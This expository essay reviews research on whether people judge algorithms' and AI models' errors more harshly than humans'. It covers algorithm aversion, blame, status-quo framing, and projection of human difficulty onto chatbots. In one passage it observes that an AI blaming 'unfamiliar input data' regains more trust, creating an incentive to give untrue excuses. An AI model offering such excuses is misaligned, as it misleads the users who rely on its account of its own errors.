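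When a model's stated confidence is unreliable, inconsistent answers can serve as a warning instead. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is wrong on 40 per cent of its attempts at a question. If the office asks five times, the model will give both answers at least once in 91 per cent of cases, whatever confidence it states.

A steady error gives no such warning, since all five answers agree. The office may then trust the answer more, and a second company's model may give the same answer. If a program misreads one supplier's invoices the same way every time, the office will probably find out only when somebody compares its payments with what the supplier says it is owed.

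## Whether the same mistake is judged more harshly when a machine makes it

Suppose the office discovers that it has overpaid a supplier for a year because a clerk or a program misread invoices. The manager has to decide how serious the mistake was, who is to blame, and whether the clerk or program should keep reading invoices. A same-error comparison tests whether the manager's answers depend on which of them made the mistake.

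The results depend a good deal on which question researchers ask. People usually find a machine's mistake less acceptable than a person's and are quicker to stop using the machine, but they blame it less.

### Forecasters who saw the algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues had people forecast real outcomes and then choose whose forecasts to bet on. In three of the five experiments, participants played business school admissions officers. They read information about past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interviews, and estimated how each had ranked in their class on a measure combining grades, classmates' respect and early career success. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of airline passengers leaving them. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

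In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly varied what participants did first. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one experiment were a stranger's.

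People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the admissions forecasts, and nearly twice as large in the airline passenger forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the human and the model make forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who knew nothing about its record, though in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due to chance.

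In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had seen its forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who had seen nothing and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could have been due to chance.

This may be a double standard, though people may also have other reasons to stand by their own judgement. When the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing the errors lowered confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79 and in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. That difference is much smaller than when people were judging their own forecasts. But the human forecasters' mistakes were larger than the model's, so an even-handed observer should have lost more confidence in the humans.

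This work measured what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited it as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general.

### Identical bad advice

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, made a cleaner comparison by giving people the same bad advice from either a person or a computer. According to Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*, 160 students made 14 forecasts for scheduling hospital rooms, an unfamiliar task. At first, they used the human's advice no more than the computer's. After the adviser gave them faulty advice half-way through, use of the computer's advice fell from 70 per cent to less than 45 per cent, while use of the human's fell by only about 5 per cent.

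Both advisers made the same error, and the students weren't judging their own work, so pride in their own forecasts can't explain the result. The students also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either.

In a later experiment, Prahl (2018, *Mortal Versus Machine*) replaced some participants' human adviser with an automated one. People judged the machine more harshly than a human after bad advice, and even more so when it had replaced a human. Many offices introduce software this way, so experiments in which participants have only one adviser may understate the reaction in those offices.

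Not every study finds the steeper fall. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to decide how high to stack sandbags beside a river. Participants forecast the water level, saw a forecast that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert, and could then change their own. The researchers measured the weight that participants gave to the advice:

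weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|.

Someone who first forecasts 200 centimetres, gets the advice 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

In the first of ten rounds, the advice was bad, and participants who followed it lost 30 per cent of their tokens. In the other nine it was good. After the bad advice, participants were no more likely to abandon the algorithm than the expert, and in later rounds their use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. Over the whole experiment, they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31.

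Only 87 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its design may also have led participants to judge the algorithm less harshly. Prahl and Van Swol's students had come to rely on good advice before it failed, whereas here the failure came first. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have helped them treat one bad forecast as an exception.

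OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two further experiments, in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with help from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error, and usually apologised. The weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human, so people penalised the AI more but also penalised the human substantially. The fall in people's stated confidence did not differ detectably between the two advisers.

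### Less acceptance, less blame

A person who stops following an adviser has made a practical decision and may not be angry. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, therefore asked about several reactions to one mistake. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm had wrongly rejected John's application for a job or a mortgage. The main analysis covered 709 people, who answered on five-point scales.

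| Reaction | Person erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Blame for the decision maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Accountability of the decision maker | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Train the person / improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the person / stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

Participants blamed the algorithm less than the human and also forgave it less. Many of them may have thought that software can't really deserve either blame or forgiveness, which would explain both results better than a simple difference in anger.

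The largest difference is in the last row, but the penalties it compares are very different. Firing people takes away their income, and software has no income to lose. A manager might therefore fire a clerk only for repeated mistakes but switch off a program after one, even if they think the two mistakes are equally bad. Participants were about equally willing to keep dealing with the company whether a person or a program made the mistake.

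The gap in acceptance was not large (0.22 points), and it was about the same whether the rejection harmed John a little or a lot.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and other people to make mistakes. A machine's error therefore surprises them, and they remember it. Leffrang and colleagues take this idea from earlier work by Dzindolet and others.

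People do expect too much of algorithms, but they also expect too much of themselves. In the larger airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They thought they would get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen their own results expected to get 8 right. Both expectations were about half as high among people who had seen the errors. On this measure, people seem to have learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, in proportion to what they had expected.

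A related explanation is that people want a perfect answer and think only a human could give one. Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for this. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right. Even among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, a smaller share bet on it after seeing its forecasts (55 per cent) than without seeing them (63 per cent).

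Renier and colleagues tried to change expectations directly by telling some participants that the algorithm usually performed better than people and others that it performed equally well. If high expectations made errors less acceptable, the first group should have reacted more harshly, but the two groups did not differ detectably. This counts against the explanation, though not decisively, because participants could believe the algorithm was better than a recruiter without expecting it to be perfect.

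High expectations can sometimes make a stronger reaction to a machine's error reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of programs are sound and err on 2 per cent of cases, while the other 10 per cent have a fault and err on half. A program chosen at random will err on 6.8 per cent of cases on average. Suppose also that every clerk errs on 6.8 per cent of cases, from ordinary lapses. After one error, the clerk's expected error rate is still 6.8 per cent, but the program has a 74 per cent chance of being faulty, so its expected error rate rises to about 37 per cent. Someone who believed these numbers would be right to worry more about the program.

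This would not excuse the participants who watched the model beat the human over a series of forecasts, because they no longer had to guess from a single error whether the model was sound.

### Learning from mistakes, and generalising from them

People may also forgive a person because they expect the person to do better next time. Participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues thought the human forecaster was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

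Their belief about learning was a poor reason to bet on the human in these experiments, though it may be right in general. Nobody got feedback during the paid forecasts, so people couldn't learn from their mistakes at that stage. Practice hadn't obviously helped either. In the first admissions experiment, people's average error was 26.7 percentiles in practice and 26.6 in the paid forecasts, although the second figure includes people who had not practised.

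Leffrang and colleagues cite a better test, in which participants who saw an algorithm improve over time relied on it more. The experiments on apologies suggest that a promise to improve is less persuasive. After an error in estimating weight, an AI that blamed unfamiliar input data regained more trust than one that admitted its own limitations and implied that it would improve. Perhaps people doubted that it would. The result also creates an incentive to blame the data even when that explanation is untrue.

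Whether a machine's mistakes get corrected depends on who maintains it. The statistical model in the admissions task would have kept making the same errors forever, but a supplier that listens to complaints can correct a program in every office with one update. People who assume that programs never improve will judge such a supplier too harshly, although their judgment will be about right if the supplier ignores complaints.

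If people think of programs as rigid, they may also conclude from one failure that a program will fail in every similar case. In the sandbag experiment, participants used the algorithm more as its good forecasts accumulated, which suggests that any such belief does not last.

Distrusting all algorithms because one of them failed would be a bigger step. We can't tell from the experiments so far how often people do this, because each participant dealt with only one algorithm. It would be reasonable to distrust copies of the program that failed, since they share its faults. If a language model failed, it would be partly reasonable to distrust those from other companies, since they share some errors. It would make little sense to distrust, say, a navigation device because a mortgage program failed.

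### Which of the two is normal

In most of these experiments, the human was the usual decision maker and the machine was the newcomer. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people were partly reacting to the machine being new. They told 1,199 Americans that either people or algorithms normally did a job. They said the normal method had been in place for ten years, that 85 per cent of the field used it, and that the system depended on it.

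In one story, a person or an algorithm looked through 100 old college applications to find the 30 students who had gone on to fail, and missed 16 of them. In the other, a person or an algorithm tested 100 loudspeakers and missed 12 of the 30 faulty ones. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6, and said whether people or algorithms should do the job in future.

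| | Seriousness, person erred | Seriousness, algorithm erred | Would still choose the person who erred | Would still choose the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, people normally decide | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms normally decide | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people normally test | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms normally test | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

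When algorithms were the normal method, the gap between how serious participants considered the algorithm's mistake and the person's shrank by more than half. Participants no longer preferred the human in the admissions story, and they preferred the algorithm in the other story. In the admissions story, the gap shrank mostly because participants judged the person more harshly. More lenient judgments of the algorithm contributed much less.

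Tariq and colleagues conclude that the status quo plays an important part, and the table supports this. But each row compares an established method with a new one, so it mixes the effect of being new with the effect of being a machine. Comparing the established methods with each other after both have erred separates the two effects. In the admissions story, 55 per cent of participants would keep the established human method after its errors, but only 19 per cent would keep the established algorithm. For loudspeakers, the figures are 48 and 31 per cent. In both stories, participants also rated the established algorithm's errors as more serious than the established person's. So being new explains a good part of the harsher judgement, but not all of it.

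The experiment can't show which part of the description mattered. If a college has been told that its whole system depends on a method, it has a practical reason to keep that method after a mistake. Ten years of use may also suggest a good record, which would be evidence about future errors rather than just familiarity.

### Judging people by intention and machines by outcome

The mistakes discussed so far were mostly failures of prediction or detection, which nobody would suspect of being deliberate. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to a much wider range of conduct, including physical harm, plagiarism, surveillance and unfair hiring. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about the same actions performed by either people or machines.

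In one scenario, reproduced in slides by ANITI (2022), a research institute in Toulouse, an excavator driver fails to notice a grave and digs through it. Others involve a car accident and an emergency system that has to respond to a tsunami. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2021), Hidalgo reports that people judged the self-driving car's action to be more harmful and more immoral than exactly the same action by a human driver. They also judged the machine more harshly in the tsunami scenario.

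Participants rated each action for harm, intention and moral wrongness, and the researchers looked for a formula that would predict wrongness from harm and intention. They needed different formulas for machines and people, as Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. The wrongness ratings rose almost entirely with harm when a machine acted, but with harm multiplied by intention when a person did.

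Suppose, with invented numbers on scales from 0 to 10, that

wrongness for a machine = 0.5 × harm,

wrongness for a person = 0.1 × harm × intention.

| | Harm | Intention | Wrongness for a person | Wrongness for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Deliberate act | 8 | 9 | 7.2 | 4 |

An accident involves very little intention, so multiplying the harm by the intention makes a person's action seem hardly wrong, however bad the result. People don't make this reduction for a machine, so they judge it more harshly for the same accident. When the harm is deliberate, they judge the person more harshly.

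The two groups also rated intention differently. They tended to think that a person had either meant to do something or hadn't, but rated machines' intentions within a narrower range. They could therefore excuse a driver completely in a clear accident, but seldom excused a self-driving car in the same way.

The formula may also explain the result of an earlier experiment, which used a dilemma in which a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. People blamed a human for diverting the train and a robot for failing to divert it. If people judge a robot only by the outcome, they would expect it to save the larger number. However, when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference, which could have been chance.

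The evidence for the formula also has limits. The same people supplied all three ratings, so someone who already thought an action was wrong may have rated it as more harmful for that reason. Participants only read short descriptions, and all lived in the United States. Hidalgo and colleagues defend the descriptions by arguing that most people will learn about machines' actions in a similar way, through stories in the news or on social media. They also say that the pattern explains many of their scenarios but not all.

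The people who built a machine had intentions and may have been careful or careless, even if it is unclear what the program itself could mean to do. Someone who judges only the outcome will treat a company that tested its car for years the same as one that rushed it onto the road. We normally do consider care when we judge a human driver, for example by asking whether they were looking where they were going.

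### Where people are easier on the machine

If intention counts for less when a machine acts, people should be more lenient towards machines when the worst part of an act is its motive, as in discrimination. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged humans more harshly than machines for biased decisions about hiring, admissions and promotion, and gave humans more credit for correcting a bias. The difference was small and came mostly from the intentions that people saw behind the decisions. Hidalgo said in City Journal's *Man Judging Machine* that people mostly judge biased humans and biased machines quite similarly.

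An applicant rejected because of bias loses the job whether or not anyone was prejudiced. Hidalgo points out that American law prohibits discriminatory actions regardless of intent. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality took a similar view in a 1988 case that Renier and colleagues describe. St George's Hospital Medical School had used a computer program to choose applicants for interview, and the program reproduced an existing bias against women. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination.

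People can also be too reluctant to correct a machine. The blog post *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes an experiment in which teachers graded work using a recommended grade from either a colleague or an algorithm. When the work deserved 8 out of 10 and the recommendation was 5, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm stayed closer to it, and their grades were 22 per cent further from the correct one than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the work deserved 2 and the recommendation was again 5, the source made no measurable difference.

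These teachers had not forgiven the algorithm for a mistake, because nobody had told them it had made one. But a pupil whose grade is too low is just as badly off whether or not the teacher knows. Experiments that begin by pointing out an error miss the cases in which people don't notice an error because they trust the machine.

Logg and colleagues call the preference for algorithmic over human judgement *algorithm appreciation*. This preference is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, since people may prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it fail. According to Leffrang and colleagues, the preference is weaker among experts and when people compare the algorithm's forecast with their own. A doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind is therefore less likely to defer to a program than a patient with no idea what is wrong.

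### Blame for the people around the machine

When people blame a machine less, they may blame someone else instead, or nobody. Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. An employee who copies another company's advertisement can take much of the blame, but if a program copies it, the next person to blame is the manager who chose to use the program.

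Yet Renier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people hold organisations less accountable for technological failures than for human ones. Both results could be true if a manager gets a larger share of the blame when a machine errs, while the company as a whole gets less. A company might then prefer to blame a bad decision on software, even though managers decided how to use the software.

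Dietvorst and colleagues mention research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. This gives doctors a reason not to consult an algorithm, or at least not to tell the patient, even when it would give better advice.

### What predicts the reaction

People's beliefs about the task matter even before anything goes wrong. In experiments with more than 1,100 online workers, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) found that people's use of AI advice depended on whether they thought AI or humans did better at the task.

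*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a review that pooled many earlier studies, adds a second condition. People tend to prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and also see no need for a decision tailored to the individual, as National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* explains. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human, by about half a standard deviation on average. So patients who feel that their own circumstances matter may want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even when a program is more accurate.

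Decisions about jobs fit this account. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People reacted less favourably when algorithms made personnel decisions, on measures such as fairness, trust and the attractiveness of the employer. The size of the difference varied with how much of the decision the algorithm made and how people dealt with it.

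These reviews cover general preferences, which may differ from reactions to a known mistake. Reading invoices seems to meet both conditions for preferring a machine, since a program can be good at it and no supplier expects personal treatment. So the office might welcome the program but drop it after the overpayment, as Prahl and Van Swol's students dropped their computer adviser. The manager would be more likely to keep it if the whole trade had used such programs for ten years, and less likely if it had just replaced a well-liked clerk.

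Companies can influence the reaction somewhat. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found that the methods worked on average, with an effect size of 0.23, which is usually considered small. A company should not always want a larger effect, because a manager is right to drop a program that is still misreading invoices.

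## Whether strange errors cost more trust than ordinary ones

Suppose the manager can choose between two programs, each of which misreads one invoice in twenty. The first fails on faded photocopies that a clerk would have to hold up to the light. The second reads those without trouble, but on some clear invoices it enters the date as the amount due. Many managers would probably trust the second program less, even though the error rates are equal. An equal-rate comparison tests this by keeping the number of errors the same and changing the kind of error.

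Most researchers create strange errors by having the machine fail on items that people find easy. Difficulty is only a rough substitute for strangeness, since people also make slips on easy items, but it is much easier to measure.

### Errors on items that people find easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less than people who saw it miss difficult ones, and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They should have disagreed with it less often on those trials, because an aid that missed only easy targets was more reliable there.

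In the second experiment, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. Errors on easy trials again made people disagree with the aid more on difficult trials, whether those errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid err on easy trials became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall.

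Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, gave 225 people 30 sentences each from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop they wanted. Each sentence came with a label, "jacket" or "laptop", and participants said whether they agreed. Three groups of 45 people saw eight wrong labels, an accuracy of 73 per cent. For one group, the wrong labels were all on easy sentences, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". For another, they were on difficult sentences, and for the third on practically impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

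Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been right. Their average estimates were 66 per cent when the errors were on easy sentences, 73 per cent for difficult ones and 78 per cent for impossible ones. So eight errors seemed worse on easy sentences than on harder ones. But participants may just have noticed more of the errors on easy sentences. We can check this by converting the percentages into numbers of labels out of 30.

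| Errors were on | Actual errors | Labels participants disagreed with | Errors they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 8 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Difficult sentences | 8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Impossible sentences | 8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

People who saw the easy errors had disagreed with about eleven labels and estimated about ten errors, so they weren't exaggerating what they had seen. The others estimated more errors than they had objected to. Many had accepted a doubtful label because they couldn't tell whether it was right, and they may have remembered their doubts. When all 30 labels were right but two-thirds of the sentences were difficult or impossible, participants thought only 82 per cent of the labels were right.

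This experiment therefore doesn't show that people judge a source more harshly for a strange error than for an ordinary one they also noticed. The participants also didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the result may apply to both. Still, an office manager won't notice every error either, so a program whose errors are all obvious will get a worse reputation than an equally accurate one whose errors are hard to spot, even though obvious errors are easier to correct.

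### Why an easy failure looks so bad

People might draw larger conclusions from a machine's failure on an easy task than from its failure on a hard one, even when they notice both. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) suggests that this is because people judge a machine as they would judge a student. They assume that it has a general level of ability, and that its chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Able students hardly ever fail easy tasks, while everybody fails hard ones fairly often, so failing an easy task is much stronger evidence of low ability.

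Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all students are able and half are not. Able students fail 2 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, while the others fail 30 and 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a student who has failed one easy task is able is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.06.

The same calculation gives the other results.

| What we see | Chance if able | Chance if not able | Probability of being able afterwards |
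|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Solves an easy task | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Solves a hard task | 50% | 10% | 83% |

One failure on an easy task reduces our confidence from 50 to 6 per cent, whereas a failure on a hard task reduces it only to 36. Success on an easy task hardly raises our confidence, but success on a hard one raises it a lot.

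This reasoning is sound as long as the tasks people call easy or hard are also easy or hard for whoever is doing them. Suppose instead that good programs fail 20 per cent of tasks and poor ones 40 per cent, however hard people find those tasks. After one failure, whether on an easy task or a hard one, the probability that a program is good is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33 per cent. Someone who applies the table for students will think far too badly of the program if it fails an easy task, and far too well of it if it solves a hard one.

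*Human projection* is the assumption that what is hard or easy, similar or different, for people is so for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux allow it to be partial. In their model, the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for the machine is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the machine),

where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who relies on human difficulty alone. The less reliable a person's information about the machine, the larger λ should be. This makes projection a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about the machine. Whether it is a good guess depends on how closely the machine's failures follow human difficulty.

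### Predictions about mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody got right.

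They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other.

When the share of people failing a question rose by 10 percentage points, predicted accuracy fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual accuracy barely changed. People expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and 65 per cent of the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

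A second part tested how people react to a single result. Participants first estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved a hard question. They then saw the result on a different question, either very easy or very hard, and could revise their estimate. As the model predicts, a failure lowered the estimate more if the question was easy, and a success raised it more if the question was hard.

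The question's difficulty had a modest effect after a failure. For every 10 points of difficulty, the estimate for ChatGPT fell by about 0.8 points less. Failing a question that 10 per cent of people fail therefore lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failing one that 80 per cent fail. That is much less than the difference between 6 and 36 per cent in the invented example, partly because participants already had opinions about ChatGPT and one answer didn't change them much.

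ChatGPT's flat record also comes from one old model and one test. For newer models, human difficulty may be a weak guide rather than a useless one. On the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, people's success rates and models' were only weakly related. It is therefore reasonable to project a little from human difficulty to a model's performance, but failure on an easy puzzle is still much weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

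### All or nothing

Projection can also make people trust a machine too much. If someone sees a program beat people at hard problems and believes that one ability produces all its answers, they will expect it to beat people at easy problems too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a user who projects completely therefore ends up using a machine for everything or for nothing. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a user who never tries the machine sees no results that might change their mind.

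To test this, they told participants that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. People solved 78 per cent of the blue problems and 23 per cent of the green, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time and saw after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final decision about ten problems of each colour.

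For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was called a black box in the instructions, which included nothing that suggested a person. In the final decision, 34 per cent of the Morgan group gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

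Trusting the AI with every problem after 60 results was a small mistake. On average, the best policy solves 14.4 of the 20 problems. Giving them all to the AI solves 13.2, about one fewer, whereas rejecting the AI and giving them all to people solves 10.1, more than four fewer.

The evidence that the black box improved decisions is also weaker than the evidence that it made people more cautious. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but no more of them chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so in the second round they stated the school levels. The evidence of improvement therefore comes from only 117 people. Even so, the experiment suggests that making a machine seem human has a drawback. Companies do it to win users' trust, but it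 may also encourage users to expect human strengths and weaknesses.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The clearest evidence that strangeness itself reduces trust comes from Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with questions whose answers the site's staff have checked, and displays the answer to the closest match instead of writing its own. When the match is wrong, the parent gets a good answer to a different question.

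Some mismatches between question and answer are easier to understand than others. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a hurried person might have misread the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much odder.

Dreyfuss and Raux looked for such cases among about 2,200 real conversations. They had parents rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They ended up with five pairs of conversations in which two users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, but one answer was much less reasonable than the other.

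They then recruited 905 people who were parents of young children, expecting a child or hoping to have one. Everyone saw three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the reasonable kind for 451 people and the unreasonable kind for the other 454. After each answer, participants estimated how often Dewey was right and rated how much they trusted it.

Both groups thought less of Dewey after the useless answers, but the drop in trust was 75 per cent larger, and the drop in estimated accuracy 80 per cent larger, among those who had seen the unreasonable ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable errors, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group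 and 1.3 per cent of the second used it. That is only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

Papenmeier and colleagues' explanation, that people overlook some errors, doesn't fit this result well. Participants were urged to read carefully, and other parents had rated both kinds of answer as useless. The two kinds differed in how easily a reader could imagine a person making the same mistake. But with only five pairs of answers, some of the effect could depend on the particular answers used.

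Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the extra distrust was unwarranted. Dewey measures similarity between questions differently than people do, so confusing car seats with baby food doesn't mean it is bad at finding answers in general. Most of its answers were very useful.

This is convincing about Dewey, but the participants didn't know how Dewey worked, so they had to judge it as one of many chatbots they might have come across. If chatbots that give baby-food answers to car-seat questions are usually worse than those that make more understandable mistakes, it was sensible to trust Dewey less. The experiment can't show whether they are worse, because it studied only one chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias, and accept that it could be entirely rational for someone with so little information.

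The unreasonable answer may be the safer of the two because it is plainly wrong, like the advice to walk to the car wash. A tired parent might take longer to realise that an answer about installing the seat hasn't helped.

### What people conclude from one answer

A model that has made no strange errors so far can also disappoint a user. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, and could change their estimate after seeing whether it had got a different question right. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

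For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Learning that a model knew about a television sitcom, for instance, shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of its arithmetic. To find pairs where they did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted that people would revise them 46 per cent of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

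It also predicted that people would learn little from seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour, but that a wrong answer would make them doubt the model on complex chemistry. We should expect this if people judge models as they judge students, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns do not hold for every pair of questions.

They also show how a better model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. A user who sees the second solve multivariable problems may trust it with all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

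In their comparison of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst if users relied on a model only when they were 99 per cent sure it was right, because GPT-4's successes led people to expect too much of it elsewhere. The differences in the second case were small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and all eight models are now old. The calculation also used the small language model's predictions of what people would believe.

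MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were quite good at judging from one answer whether a person would get a related question right, but much worse at judging this for language models. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, says the models lack the patterns of expertise that people have. The article suggests that people may get better at these judgments as they use the models more.

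More recent evidence gives only limited support for that hope. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. People's predictions leaned towards their own choices about as strongly as when they predicted other people's. Those with more experience of AI leaned towards their own choices just as much, and their predictions were no more accurate. The study tested whether people project their preferences onto AI, not their sense of what is difficult, so experience might still help them judge which tasks are difficult for AI.

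Feedback seems to help people estimate accuracy. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had people estimate how many of 12 trivia questions an AI or another person would get right, over 16 rounds. Participants who learned the true score after each round adjusted their estimates quickly in the first four to six rounds, then slowly. Everyday users rarely get such prompt feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may use it for years without learning which answers were wrong, and will mostly remember the obvious errors.

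### An experiment that found no clear penalty

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in how much errors on easy and hard tasks put people off. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram of connected boxes from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, which had as few as three boxes, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex, which had up to seven.

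Participants then bid for the use of the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is what the attempt is worth to the bidder. Someone who cared only about average winnings and thought the tool had an even chance of success would bid 25 cents.

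The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also expected strangeness to matter more when there were several errors, but it did not.

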